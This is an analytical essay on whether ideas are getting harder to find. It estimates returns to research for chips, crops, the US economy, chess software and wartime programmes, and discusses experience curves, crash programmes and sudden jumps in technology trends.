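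Ha and Howitt (2007), in *Accounting for Trends in Productivity and R&D*, tested the variety theory against Charles Jones's theory, in which steady growth requires the amount of research to keep growing. American R&D spending stayed between 2.1% and 2.9% of GDP from 1957 to 2000, so the variety theory predicts steady TFP growth. But the growth rate of the research workforce fell by more than two-thirds after 1953, so under Jones's theory TFP growth should eventually have fallen too. By 2000 it hadn't, and the variety theory's forecasts had been more accurate.

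Growth in Jones's theory responds only eventually, and Ha and Howitt themselves show that this can take a long time when β is small. Their data also end during the productivity boom of the late 1990s. In the series Philippon uses, which removes gains from education, American TFP growth fell from around 2% a year in the early 1950s to about 0.5% after 2010, the direction Jones's theory predicts. Herzer argues that some tests of the variety theory can wrongly indicate that the R&D share is stable, and finds strong evidence for Jones's theory using methods meant to avoid this problem.

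Bloom and colleagues answer this objection with their studies of single products. New kinds of product elsewhere can't dilute research on chip density or on the seed of a single crop, yet research productivity fell there too. Product variety may therefore explain part of the national pattern, but it can't explain the decline within a single product. An AI developer that put many more researchers to work on one series of models would be in the same position as the chipmakers.

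### Producing ideas and profiting from them

All of these measures treat research and its economic effect as a single step. Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026) examine the two separately in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*. They assembled a 45-year record of patenting by all American firms, then asked how many patents firms get from their research and how much growth is associated with those patents.

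The first link, from R&D to patents, has not generally weakened. Average patents per unit of R&D have increased, and a given percentage increase in R&D brings at least as large a percentage increase in patents as it used to. The second link, from patents to output per worker, has not weakened either. Firms whose patenting grows faster still see faster growth in output per worker, by a fairly steady margin. But the growth that remains after Fort and colleagues account for patenting has declined, so firms with the same growth in patents now grow more slowly than they once did.

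This is evidence against the idea that researchers are running out of discoveries, but its strength depends on how well patents measure discoveries. Firms can split one invention into several patents or start protecting smaller inventions, and patents per researcher would then rise without any improvement in research. The steady link between patents and productivity makes a large fall in the value of patents less likely, but doesn't rule it out. Because the link is between growth rates, each additional patent could still add less to productivity as a firm's total increases.

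If patents are a reasonable measure, the cause of slower growth lies somewhere between invention and its effect on the economy. Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find* proposes that ideas may have become harder to sell. *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth*, from the Economic Innovation Group, an American think tank, points out that if the main constraint is that each researcher contributes less, adding a vast number of AI researchers is an obvious remedy. If the constraint comes after invention, AI researchers might improve AI software quickly while productivity in the wider economy rises much more slowly.

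## Returns to research across fields and periods

Research productivity fell by about 7% a year for both soybean seeds and computer chips, but the returns to research, r, were about thirty times higher for chips. This measure is the growth rate of a technology divided by the growth rate of research effort. The number of transistors on a chip grew by 35% a year while effort grew by about 7%, which gives an r of 5, so each doubling of effort accompanied a 32-fold increase in the transistor count. In the American economy since the 1930s, total factor productivity (TFP) has grown by about 1.5% a year and research effort by 4.3%, which gives an r of 0.35, so each doubling of effort accompanied a rise in TFP of about 27%.

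Research productivity fell in both cases, at a rate equal to the difficulty exponent β multiplied by the growth rate of the technology. For chips, β is only 0.2, so 1% of progress makes the next 1% about 0.2% harder to achieve. But chips improved by 35% a year, so research productivity fell by 7% a year (0.2 × 35%). For the whole economy, β is about 3.4 and TFP grew by only 1.5% a year, so research productivity fell by about 5% a year (3.4 × 1.5%). Bloom and colleagues suggest that demand for computing grew so fast that expanding chip research remained worthwhile even as its productivity fell.

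They calculate β for every case in which they measured progress in percentages, dividing the yearly fall in research productivity by the yearly growth of the technology. They assume λ = 1, so r is 1/β. A lower λ would lower β in about the same proportion and leave r almost unchanged. They leave out medicine because they measured its progress in years of life, which would make β depend on the unit.

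| Output and the research counted | β | r | Long-run effect of doubling effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors per chip | 0.2 | 5 | × 32 |
| US economy | 3.4 | 0.29 | × 1.23 |
| Corn, seed research only | 7.2 | 0.14 | × 1.10 |
| Corn, with crop protection | 4.5 | 0.22 | × 1.17 |
| Soybeans, seed research only | 6.3 | 0.16 | × 1.12 |
| Soybeans, with crop protection | 3.8 | 0.26 | × 1.20 |
| Wheat, seed research only | 6.8 | 0.15 | × 1.11 |
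| Wheat, with crop protection | 3.7 | 0.27 | × 1.21 |
| Cotton, seed research only | 2.5 | 0.40 | × 1.32 |
| Cotton, with crop protection | −0.9 | none | none |
| Listed companies, sales | 1.1 | 0.91 | × 1.88 |
| Listed companies, market value | 0.9 | 1.1 | × 2.16 |
| Listed companies, employment | 1.8 | 0.56 | × 1.47 |
| Listed companies, sales per worker | 1.1 | 0.91 | × 1.88 |

The economy's r is 0.29 here, not 0.35, because this method attributes the slowdown in TFP growth to ideas getting harder to find. The method fails for cotton with crop protection because research productivity rose. That makes β negative, which would mean a fixed group of researchers could improve yields at an ever faster percentage rate. Dividing the growth of yields (about 1.4% a year) by the growth of effort (1.3%) gives an r of about 1.1 instead. But yield growth nearly tripled over the period, so cotton was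 far from the steady growth that the division requires.

The value of r also depends on which research economists count. For chips, Bloom and colleagues' alternative counts rise 8-fold and 26-fold instead of 18-fold, which puts r at 7.2 and 4.6 respectively. Counting only Intel's research would reduce r to 2.6. For the American economy, Ekerdt and Wu count researchers instead of dividing spending by a wage, and their figures imply an r of 0.58. Correcting for the falling average ability of researchers, as they do, raises r to 1.08.

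Even allowing for these large uncertainties, r differs between fields. Measuring chips by the narrowness of their parts would halve their r to 2.5, still more than ten times the 0.22 for corn with crop protection. Lowering it to 0.22 would require measuring progress by roughly the twenty-third root of the transistor count, which is not a plausible measure of technology. Related fields may have similar values, since corn, soybeans and wheat fall between 0.22 and 0.27 when crop protection is included, but cotton falls outside that range.

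### Why a field might have a constant exponent

Even if each field has its own r, it's not obvious why it should stay the same as the technology improves. *Research, Patenting, and Technological Change* (Kortum 1997) offers one possible reason it might. The paper tries to explain why American patenting and productivity growth stayed roughly constant over four decades while research employment rose sixfold. In its model, researchers search for better techniques by sampling at random, and each breakthrough makes the next one harder to find.

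Suppose the bicycle maker's engineers test battery recipes at random and always use the best one so far. After K tests, the chance that the next recipe is a new record is about 1/K, because each recipe tested is equally likely to be the best. Charles Jones (2022), in *Recipes and Economic Growth*, proves a general version of this result and uses it to work out how quickly the best recipe improves, which depends on how rare very good recipes are.

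One possibility is a Pareto distribution, in which the chance that a recipe beats quality A is A^(−β). Setting this equal to 1/K gives

A^(−β) ≈ 1/K, and so A ≈ K^(1/β)

Every doubling of the number of tests multiplies quality by the same factor, 2^(1/β), so the returns to research are 1/β at every level of technology. With β = 2, the firm needs four times as many tests to go from 50 km to 100 km, and four times as many again to reach 200 km. K counts all past tests and E counts research in a single year, but they grow at the same rate when effort grows exponentially, so r is the same for both.

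With a thinner tail, excellent recipes are much rarer. In an exponential distribution, the chance of beating A is e^(−θA), where θ sets how quickly the chance shrinks:

e^(−θA) ≈ 1/K, and so A ≈ (ln K)/θ

Now each doubling of K adds a fixed distance, say 5 km. The firm then reaches 50 km after about a thousand tests, 100 km after about a million, and 200 km after about a trillion. The returns to research are 1/ln K, which falls from 0.14 after a thousand tests to 0.07 after a million and keeps falling. If the number of tests grows exponentially, the range rises in a straight line, much as Philippon says TFP does.

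Kortum's *A Model of Research, Patenting, and Productivity Growth* (1994), the working paper that preceded his article, uses patents to argue for the Pareto case. The number of records each year, meaning tests that beat all earlier ones, equals the number of new tests divided by the number of past tests, so it stays constant when research grows exponentially, whichever distribution applies. If patents represent these records and productivity grows at a constant percentage rate, each patent must bring the same percentage improvement on average. Only the Pareto family of distributions has this property. Kortum reports that patent applications by American inventors showed little trend after the 1920s, and that patents granted to domestic inventors in France, Germany and Britain showed none between 1952 and 1990.

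Charles Jones points out that patents, breakthrough patents and academic publications have risen substantially over time, which counts against a constant flow of breakthroughs. He shows that a thin tail can still produce exponential growth if ideas are combinations of ingredients. N ingredients can make 2^N recipes, so the logarithm of the number of recipes is proportional to N, and the best recipe improves in proportion to N. If N grows exponentially, so does the technology. However, each new ingredient doubles the number of recipes to evaluate, and Jones assumes that researchers can keep up. If the number of recipes they evaluate grows only exponentially, N and the technology grow linearly.

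Random search also fits chips badly. With a Pareto tail and a β of 0.2, half of all breakthroughs would multiply the number of transistors by more than 32, a gain that took chipmakers about ten years. The model becomes more realistic if researchers learn where to look. *Innovation as a search process*, a lecture note on Kortum's model, shows that if the worst possible discovery improves in proportion to the current technology, a constant number of researchers can sustain constant percentage growth, which is Romer's rule. If the worst discovery improves less than proportionally, β lies between zero and its value for undirected search. This could explain why β is so low for chips. But r would then stay constant only if researchers' ability to direct their search also kept improving at the right rate, and the model gives no reason to expect that.

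Research can get harder even when good ideas remain plentiful. In *The Burden of Knowledge and the 'Death of the Renaissance Man'* (2009), Benjamin Jones argues that as knowledge accumulates, each generation of inventors has more to learn before it can add anything. Inventors can study for longer or specialise more narrowly, but either choice reduces what one person can achieve and makes teamwork more important. As Bloom and colleagues note, Jones finds that inventors' age at first patent and the size of research teams have both risen. He argues that the same mechanism can explain longer doctorates.

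In the law of motion, this burden raises β, because research becomes less productive as the technology level rises. But it gives no reason for β to be constant. Suppose a 43-year career initially includes five years of training, and each doubling of the technology level adds five more. The time left for research falls from 38 years to 33, a loss of 13%, then to 28, a loss of 15%, and the percentage loss keeps growing unless inventors specialise further. The burden would also be different for AI, since copying a trained model copies what it has learned. A β estimated from human research may therefore be too high for AI research, but we can't tell from the historical records how much of that β comes from the time people spend in training.

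### Estimating the two exponents

Long-run averages give r but not λ and β separately, and a forecast of a sudden acceleration needs λ. Erdil and colleagues compare dividing the growth rates with three methods that can, in principle, estimate both exponents. One is linear regression. Taking logarithms of the law of motion gives

log(speed) = log c + λ log E − β log A

which is a straight-line relationship, so ordinary regression can estimate λ and β from a series of measurements. But the logarithm of a negative speed doesn't exist, so the technology must improve in every period. American TFP fell between 1976 and 1983, which rules this method out for annual TFP data.

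They therefore use maximum likelihood for TFP. They add random shocks to the law of motion and find the exponents, constant and shock size that make the observed data most probable. This takes a lot of data, so when there are too few measurements they use Bayesian estimation, which starts with a wide range of plausible values and narrows it according to how well each value predicts the available data.

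Between 1948 and 2014, American TFP grew by 1.41% a year and research effort by 5.15%, so division gives an r of 0.27. Maximum likelihood gives 0.25, with a standard error of 0.06 if λ is positive, so the more sophisticated method adds little to the estimate of r. The separate exponents are far less certain, with λ estimated at 1.33 (standard error 0.82) and β at 5.42 (standard error 2.51).

This is because effort and technology both grew smoothly, and smooth growth fits any pair of exponents with the right ratio. Effort grew about 3.65 times as fast as TFP, so λ = 1 with β = 3.65 predicts constant growth, as does λ = 0.5 with β = 1.83. Setting both exponents to zero also predicts constant growth, but it would mean that technology advances at the same rate regardless of research effort.

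The fluctuations in real series contain some information, but in this case very little. The correlation between the logarithms of effort and TFP is 0.974. By a rule of thumb that Erdil and colleagues derive, this multiplies the effective number of observations by 1 − 0.974², or about 0.05, so the 67 years of data are worth only about three independent observations for separating λ from β. A period in which effort changed sharply and technology had not yet caught up would help much more than additional years of the same smooth growth.

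American TFP is also one of the series for which research effort doesn't significantly improve the fit (p = 0.13). Erdil and colleagues conclude that anyone who believes a growing number of researchers drove TFP growth must believe it for other reasons. This is a fair criticism of precise estimates of r, but a test with so little information would probably miss even a large effect.

Estimates of r can also credit research with growth it didn't cause. In his working paper, Kortum sets one version of his model to match other economists' estimates of how strongly productivity responds to past research. In that version, industrial research accounts for only 10–20% of observed productivity growth. If that were true of all research, dividing all TFP growth by the growth of research effort would overstate r by a factor of five to ten.

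### Chess and other software

Computer chess offers much better data. The developers of Stockfish, a free chess program, estimate how much each new version improves its playing strength. Erdil and colleagues convert these gains into computing power, treating a gain of about 99 points on the Elo rating scale as equivalent to doubling the program's thinking time. They measure effort by the number of tests per day on Fishtest, the system on which developers try out proposed changes. The data include 255 measurements of progress since 2013, and effort and progress are much less correlated than in the American economy.

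The estimates are 0.39 for λ and 0.48 for β, with standard errors below 0.1. The estimated returns to research are 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15. A λ of 0.39 means that doubling the number of tests initially speeds up progress by about 31%. The effect of effort is statistically significant here (p = 0.004).

Stockfish's efficiency grew by 55% a year while testing grew by 23%, so dividing the growth rates would have given an r of 2.4, almost three times the estimate of 0.83. With an r of 0.83, testing that grows by 23% a year can sustain progress of only about 19% a year in the long run. On this estimate, Stockfish was still in an early burst of progress, much faster than its long-run rate, and dividing the growth rates would wrongly attribute that burst to high returns. The same mistake could easily happen with any young technology, including AI software.

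The chess estimate has its own weaknesses. Developers might run more tests when a promising idea appears, in which case progress would increase effort as well as result from it. Erdil and colleagues looked for a way to correct for this and found none. Effort is also measured in tests rather than people, so the result may not apply to a project that hires more programmers without running more tests.

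Much less data is available for other kinds of software. Erdil and colleagues had only an average rate of improvement and a count of the people publishing on each subject, so they used the Bayesian method. They covered reinforcement learning, in which programs learn by trial and error; SAT solvers, which determine whether a set of logical conditions can all be true at once; and linear programming, which finds the best plan within fixed limits, such as the cheapest delivery schedule. They also estimated an r of about 1.4 for computer vision, which belongs with the evidence on AI software.

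| Software | Period | Time for efficiency to double | Median r | 90% range | r by division |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | 2015–2019 | 11 months | 1.58 | 0.46–3.67 | 1.66 |
| SAT solvers | 1997–2018 | 2 years | 3.54 | 1.28–6.90 | 4.17 |
| Linear programming | 1998–2018 | 6.3 years | 1.08 | 0.25–3.10 | 1.51 |

All three medians are above 1, but the ranges understate the uncertainty because they don't account for possible errors in the data or the law of motion. The figure for SAT solvers is the highest and has a particularly weak basis. Erdil and colleagues derived it by combining the two-year doubling time of Moore's law with a study's finding that algorithms had contributed at least as much as hardware to progress in SAT solving. With only one measurement of progress per field, they also could not check whether the law of motion fits.

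Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, a summary by the research group to which Erdil and colleagues belonged, gives chess more weight than the other software because the chess data are the best. It treats the chess result as weak evidence against runaway progress, since an r of 0.83 is just below the threshold of 1 and the standard error leaves room for values above it. It also warns that this threshold applies to efficiency gains that let the same hardware run more AI researchers. The reinforcement learning figure instead measures how little practice a program needs to learn.

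### Pooled estimates from patents and countries

Economists have also estimated λ and β in many other settings, usually by comparing countries, regions or firms. These differ in how much research they do at any one time, so they might provide the variation that a single smooth national record lacks. *Stepping on toes in the production of knowledge* (Neves and Sequeira, 2018) combines published estimates of how much the output of new knowledge rises with research resources. The average elasticity is about 0.2, so doubling research would raise output by only about 15%. The paper finds some evidence of publication bias. Estimates tend to be higher when a study measures research by labour, takes account of international links or uses techniques intended to separate cause from effect, and lower when it covers only rich countries.

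A companion analysis, *Spillovers in the production of knowledge* (Neves and Sequeira, 2018), does the same for the effect of existing knowledge, the exponent 1 − β in the law of motion. The average is slightly below 1, so β is slightly above zero, but this is too imprecise to give a value of r. With a λ of 0.2, an exponent of 0.8 implies an r of 1, 0.9 implies 2, and 0.95 implies 4.

A β near zero also seems to contradict the value of 3.4 for the American economy, probably partly because many of these studies measure knowledge by counting patents. A patent counts the same whether it improves a product by 1% or 0.1%, so the count can keep rising while the percentage gain from each patent shrinks. Countries with large stocks of old patents may also file many new ones for lasting reasons, such as their size or mix of industries, which would make old knowledge look more useful than it is. Neves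 and Sequeira find a smaller effect when studies measure knowledge by something other than the patent stock, which fits this explanation.

Individual estimates vary widely. Besiroglu, Emery-Xu and Thompson (2022), in *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D*, collect results from seven earlier studies, in which the response to research effort ranges from 0.10 to 0.85 and the exponent on existing knowledge from 0.02 to 1.44. An exponent on existing knowledge above 1 would make β negative, so a team of fixed size would make ever faster percentage progress. Even within a single set of estimates for the OECD countries, this exponent ranges from 0.02 to 0.90 depending on the model specification, which implies a β between 0.98 and 0.10.

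The pooled evidence is more useful for λ. Its estimated value is well below 1 in most of the studies collected by Besiroglu and colleagues, and in chess. If effort suddenly rises tenfold, the speed of advance rises tenfold with a λ of 1, but only 2.5-fold with the chess value of 0.39 and 1.6-fold with the pooled average of 0.2. However, patents may not appear until years after the research, so comparing the two in the same year can miss part of the response. The one study in the collection that spreads the effect of research over several years gives 0.56, while most of the other firm-level estimates lie between 0.16 and 0.34. Errors in measuring research effort would also tend to push the estimates towards zero. A λ of 0.2 is therefore probably too low for research that has had time to take effect.

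### Has r held steady within any field?

If λ and β are fixed within a field, estimates from different decades should agree, but those for the American economy don't agree closely. By Bloom and colleagues' figures, research productivity fell eightfold between the 1960s and the 2000s but only 1.7-fold between the 1980s and the 2000s, so it must have fallen about 4.7-fold in the first twenty years. If TFP followed Philippon's linear trend throughout, β was about 5.3 in the earlier period and 2.3 in the later one, assuming λ = 1. The returns to research would then have more than doubled, from 0.19 to 0.43.

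This doesn't show that research became more rewarding, because estimates over one or two decades reflect temporary changes in growth as much as changes in research itself. TFP growth slowed between the 1960s and the 1980s, and the calculation attributes the whole slowdown to ideas getting harder to find, although recessions and regulation also affect TFP. Between the 1980s and the 1990s, TFP growth recovered so strongly that research productivity rose slightly, which would make β negative for that decade.

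Cancer research is harder to reconcile with fixed exponents. Its productivity rose from 1975 until the mid-1980s, while both research effort and survival were increasing. With β above zero and λ no greater than 1, the law of motion implies that productivity should have fallen. Either β was negative at first and became positive later, as Bloom and colleagues suggest, or something other than the research being counted was reducing deaths. Productivity began to fall quickly soon after 1985, so a forecaster who had estimated β that year would have wrongly expected it to keep rising.

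The chip figures can't show whether returns changed over time, because Bloom and colleagues assumed a constant speed of advance. Ricón's narrower count of chip research grew about eightfold between 1995 and 2015, or 10% a year. If chips were still improving by 35% a year, r was about 3.4 in those two decades, compared with 5 for the whole period. But Ricón counted different companies, and the estimate for the whole period ranges from 4.6 to 7.2 based on the choice of companies alone.

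A better test is to estimate the exponents from the early part of a record and see whether they predict the rest. Erdil and colleagues did this for the chess program Stockfish, using the first 80% of the measurements. The remaining 20% were about 16 times as probable under the fitted model as under a model in which effort has no effect. This is modest support for a stable relationship over roughly two years of progress in one program. They chose the dividing point so that the early part would include a jump in 2020, when Stockfish adopted a neural network to evaluate positions. Without that jump, both models would have underestimated how often large jumps occur, and the comparison would mostly have shown which model underestimated it less.

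The American TFP record is much longer, but splitting it the same way would achieve little, because each half would provide the equivalent of fewer than two independent observations for separating λ from β.

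## Experience curves, time trends and sudden increases in effort

Statistical tests on American productivity data can't rule out that technology improves at a rate unaffected by research effort. Many individual products seem to improve this way. The price of solar panels, for example, fell by about 10% a year between 1980 and 2013, through booms, shortages and several changes in who was making them. If only time mattered, a tenfold increase in research would not speed anything up. Smooth records can't show whether effort matters, so the most useful evidence comes from occasions when effort suddenly increased.

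### Two rules for falling costs

Forecasters often use one of two simple rules. Moore's law, in its general form, holds that the cost of a technology falls by a constant percentage every year. Wright's law holds that it falls by a constant percentage every time cumulative production doubles, where cumulative production means all the units ever made. Theodore Wright, an aircraft engineer, proposed this in 1936 after finding that the cost of aeroplanes fell by about 20% per doubling. If t is time and Z is cumulative production, the rules are:

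Moore's law: cost ∝ e^(−mt)

Wright's law: cost ∝ Z^(−w)

Taken literally, Moore's law leaves no role for effort, since it is the law of motion with both exponents set to zero. Wright's law does, if making more of something also means putting more work into improving it. With λ = 1, multiplying both sides of the law of motion by A^(β−1) and adding up over time gives roughly A ∝ K^(1/β), which has the same form as Wright's law. Random search with a Pareto tail gives this result too, but here K counts all the research effort so far instead of tests. If the technology level is the inverse of cost, and research grows in step with production, Wright's exponent w equals the returns to research, r. A 20% fall in cost per doubling of cumulative production means a w of 0.32, which happens to fall within the range of 0.27 to 0.35 estimated for r in the American economy.

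Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, tested these rules and four others on 62 technologies, from transistors to beer, with 10 to 39 years of data each. For each year, they fitted every rule to the data up to that point and forecast later costs. Wright's law did best and Moore's law came close behind, with a gap at long horizons that was only borderline statistically significant. Forecast accuracy varied about ten times as much between technologies as between rules. Wright's small lead is also partly due to the test supplying the true figures for later production, which a real forecaster would have had to guess.

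Moore's law is therefore hard to beat as a forecasting rule, and Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked out how far to trust it. They treat the logarithm of cost as a random walk with a trend, so that each year's surprise permanently shifts the level from which the next year starts. If σ is the typical size of a yearly surprise, m the number of past yearly changes used to estimate the trend, and τ the number of years ahead, the expected squared error is

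σ² · (τ + τ²/m)

The first term grows because yearly surprises accumulate, and the second because any error in the estimated trend matters more the further ahead the forecast looks. With five yearly changes to learn from, the typical error is about 3σ for a forecast five years ahead and 10σ for one twenty years ahead. With sixteen yearly changes, the twenty-year figure falls to less than 7σ. Actual squared errors were about twice as large as the formula implies, because good years tend to follow good years, but they grew with the forecast horizon as predicted.

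Farmer and Lafond also found that longer histories gave better forecasts, up to the sixteen years they could test properly. If rates of improvement had often changed, old data would have made the forecasts worse. This is good evidence that many technologies improve at a steady rate over a decade or two. However, the test covered only 53 of the 66 technologies. It left out those whose costs had not clearly fallen, including crude oil, corn and nuclear power. Beyond about eleven years, progress also tended to be a little slower than forecast.

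The steady rates differ widely between technologies. The cost of DNA sequencing fell by about 57% a year, hard disks by 44% and transistors by 39%. Most industrial chemicals became 2% to 11% cheaper each year, milk 2% and carbon black, a pigment used in tyres, 1%. Costs that fell faster also strayed further from their trend each year, roughly in proportion to their rate of decline. These differences don't show whether research effort matters. Milk's cost might fall slowly because dairy research has low returns, because that research has hardly grown, or because the cost has a slow natural pace of decline that research can't change.

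### Why smooth growth hides the cause

Suppose the bicycle maker's battery packs get 20% cheaper with every doubling of cumulative production, and cumulative production doubles every three years. The packs then get 20% cheaper every three years, or about 7% a year. A forecaster who doesn't use Wright's law can fit a 7% annual decline to the same prices and make the same forecast.

The economist Devendra Sahal pointed out in 1979 that when cumulative production grows at a constant rate g, Wright's law turns into Moore's law with m = w · g. Nagy and colleagues found that production had grown roughly exponentially in almost every case, and that the measured w was close to m/g across the whole set. Such steady growth makes the two laws hard to tell apart, just as the smooth growth of research effort makes λ and β hard to separate in national data.

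The two rules give different forecasts only if the growth rate of production changes. If the bicycle maker's cumulative production began doubling every year, Wright's law would predict a 20% annual fall in the cost of a battery pack, while Moore's law would still predict 7%. Nagy and colleagues had too few such cases to tell which is right. They also tried a formula combining both rules, which matched past data well but forecast so badly that they dropped it from the comparison.

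Ordinary ups and downs in production don't help much in estimating w, because cumulative production smooths them out. Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, used data on 51 products and calculated that if production grows by about 10% a year on average, its cumulative total fluctuates only about a fifth as much as production itself. Estimates of w are precise only when the growth of cumulative production varies a lot from year to year, and in these data it rarely did.

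Lower costs can also cause higher production, because people buy more of a product when it gets cheaper. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2020), in *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?*, use a model by the economist William Nordhaus to show how this can distort estimates of the effect of experience. Suppose experience has no effect, and costs fall by 5% a year because of discoveries elsewhere. Demand grows by 5% a year anyway, and by another 5% because of the lower price. Production then grows by 10% a year, and an economist who compares costs with production will find a w of 5/10, or 0.5. Each doubling of production will seem to have cut costs by 29%. Estimates of the effect of research spending can be inflated in the same way if firms spend more on fields that are already advancing quickly.

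Some evidence favors a pure time trend. As Lafond, Bailey and colleagues report, Christopher Magee and co-authors found in 2016 that costs kept falling exponentially even in fields where the yearly number of patents had not grown exponentially. This counts against the view that a field's own research sets its pace. But a field's patents leave out discoveries borrowed from other fields, and if those fields kept expanding their research, costs could keep falling at the same rate.

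### American factories in the Second World War

The war offers a better test because the need for weapons, rather than their falling price, determined how many the United States made. American defence spending rose almost 30-fold between 1940 and 1942. Production of many items then levelled off or fell as strategy changed, so cumulative production stopped looking like a time trend. Output of Ford's M-20 armoured car, for example, reached 400 a month in September 1943 and had dropped sharply by the following spring, yet the labour needed for each car kept falling.

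Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer assembled three sets of data: monthly records of labour per unit for 152 aircraft, ships and vehicles; early and late unit costs for 523 military products; and price indices for the supply branches of the War Department. For each set, they estimated how much of the fall in cost was associated with cumulative production and how much with time.

| Outcome | Fall per doubling of cumulative production | Time trend's share of the total fall |
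|---|---|---|
| Labour per unit | 14% | 33% |
| Unit cost | 4% | 60% |
| Contract prices | 7% | 54% |

These figures come from the 2020 working paper. The published article, *Can Stimulating Demand Drive Costs Down?* (2022), also concludes that experience and outside progress contributed roughly equally to falling costs. So a sudden increase in activity sped up improvement within months, but much less than proportionally. If the estimates are right, doubling the growth rate of cumulative production would have made costs fall roughly 40% to 70% faster, because the part of the decline due to time would not have changed.

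The estimate for contract prices is weak, because the effect of experience is no longer statistically significant once the time trend is included, and it disappears if each branch is allowed its own trend. Economists also disagree about what experience stands for. Peter Thompson's study of the Liberty ships, the standard American cargo ships of the war, found that shipyards became more productive mostly because they acquired more machinery. Kazuhiro Mishina found that a Boeing plant making B-17 bombers stopped improving when production slowed, which suggests that the pressure to produce mattered more than accumulated know-how. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer don't see that pattern across their wider data, but they can't say which mechanism is responsible.

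The bigger limitation for this topic is that the wartime data come from manufacturing rather than research. Boeing froze the B-17's main design after building 134 of the eventual 6,981, so most of the gains came from building the same aircraft more cheaply. Wright's original work also looked only at better manufacturing of a fixed design, as *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* (2016) notes. Military research was growing fast during the war, and Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer had no monthly figures for it by product, so some of its effect may be hidden in both the experience estimate and the time trend. The wartime data show that improvement can respond to a sudden increase in effort, but they don't provide a value of λ for research.

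### Wartime research contracts

The war also brought a sudden increase in research. Before 1940, the federal government paid for very little research outside agriculture. Between 1940 and 1945, its new Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD) signed more than 2,200 contracts with companies and universities, worth over $9 billion in 2022 dollars. At the peak, the government funded the research behind nearly one in eight American patents, more than five times the pre-war share.

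Gross and Sampat (2023), in *America, Jump-Started*, collected the records of all these contracts and matched them to patents. They compared clusters, each covering one type of technology in one county, by the share of their 1940s patents that OSRD had funded. Before the war, the clusters that later got the most money grew in parallel with the rest. By 1970, these clusters were producing 40% to 50% more patents a year than clusters that got none. Doubling a cluster's OSRD share was associated with 20% more patents by 1960 and 30% more by 1970.

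So most of the measured gain came fifteen to twenty-five years after the money stopped. Middlesex County in Massachusetts, where the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) ran the main radar laboratory, is an extreme case. Its electronics patents rose nearly 30-fold during the war, fell briefly, and then climbed to ten times the pre-war level by 1960. Gross and Sampat attribute the later growth to new firms that started up or moved in, and to the private and public research that grew around them. They show that neither direct follow-ups to wartime inventions nor patents by the firms and inventors who had held the contracts explain it.

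This makes the study strong evidence that a burst of research funding can have lasting effects, but it can't be used to estimate λ. The later patents came from additional researchers, many of them not funded by wartime contracts, so effort was rising along with output. Some of those researchers would presumably have worked elsewhere otherwise, so one county's gain can be another's loss. Gross and Sampat do find that American patenting pulled ahead of foreign patenting in the technologies OSRD had funded, so the effect was not just due to researchers moving within the country. But the national pattern mainly shows a shift towards electronics and communications, and doesn't establish whether American technology as a whole advanced faster.

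Peacetime increases in research effort are usually too small and gradual to show much about how progress responds to effort. The budget of the US National Institutes of Health, which fund most of the country's public medical research, doubled from about $14 billion in 1998 to $27 billion in 2003. That is 15% a year, and salaries and other research costs were also rising, so effort less than doubled. If medicine responded to effort as the chess program Stockfish did, even a full doubling would have sped up progress by less than a third. New treatments often take more than ten years to get from the laboratory to patients, so the effect would be spread out and very hard to detect in death rates, which also depend on smoking, diet and research paid for by companies. A flat trend after 2003 would therefore be weak evidence about whether the extra money worked.

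### Crash programmes

The Manhattan Project and the Covid-19 vaccines are the usual examples of what happens when a government spends heavily to get a technology quickly. German chemists discovered nuclear fission in December 1938, and the United States tested a bomb in July 1945. Chinese scientists published the genome of the new coronavirus in January 2020, and regulators in Britain and the United States authorised vaccines that December. In both cases, much of the time saved came from sources other than faster research.

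Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, puts the cost of the Manhattan Project at about $23 billion in 2018 dollars, more than twice what OSRD spent on all its contracts. Most of it paid for factories and materials. The project built plants for several ways of enriching uranium and also produced plutonium, because nobody could be sure which route would work. Trying them one after another would have needed fewer people at any one time but taken years longer. Pursuing them in parallel was faster but duplicated work, which is the trade-off λ describes.

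The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful as the same weight of TNT. Over the previous thousand years or so, explosives had gone from half as powerful as TNT to twice as powerful, and at that pace the jump to nuclear weapons would have taken roughly 7,000 years. The size of the budget doesn't explain all of this gain. Fission releases far more energy than any chemical reaction, and a chain reaction needs a minimum mass of material, so there was no weak early version to improve step by step. Spending the same money on chemical explosives would have achieved nothing comparable. It is also unclear whether the first bombs delivered an explosion more cheaply than TNT did.

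The project also started at an unusual time. Grace observes that when physicists first understood that nuclear weapons were possible, it was already worth developing them on a huge scale. Nobody had spent the previous decades on the easier parts of the problem, so there were many discoveries left for a sudden effort to make. A field that has received heavy investment for years may have fewer easy discoveries left.

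The Covid-19 vaccines depended more on earlier research. Researchers had been working on messenger RNA, the genetic material in the two best-known vaccines, for decades, and earlier work on related coronaviruses had shown which protein to target. Designing a candidate therefore took days or weeks. Governments then paid for several candidates at once and for factories before anyone knew which vaccines would work. Companies overlapped stages of testing that normally follow one another, and regulators reviewed data as they came in. The large final trials still took months because researchers had to wait for enough volunteers to catch the disease. Very little of the time saved came from faster discoveries in 2020, so the episode shows how far money and urgency can shorten a development schedule, but not that the underlying science can move ten times as fast.

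### Sudden jumps in technology trends

Famous crash programmes are a biased sample, because people remember the successes. *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last updated in 2020), by the research group AI Impacts, is more systematic and searches 38 technology trends for sudden jumps. It measures each jump by how many years of progress at the earlier rate it put the technology ahead of schedule. Suppose a record stood at 600 five years ago and had been rising by 2 a year. If it now reaches 800, it has made 100 years of progress in five, so the jump is 95 years.

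Of the 38 trends, 20 had at least one jump of more than ten years' progress, and 15 had one of more than a hundred. Many of these jumps were in patchy data where the earlier trend was uncertain. After setting those aside, AI Impacts found ten events that clearly brought more than a century of progress at once, and they affected 12 of the trends. Jumps of this kind made up about 14% of the progress in an average trend.

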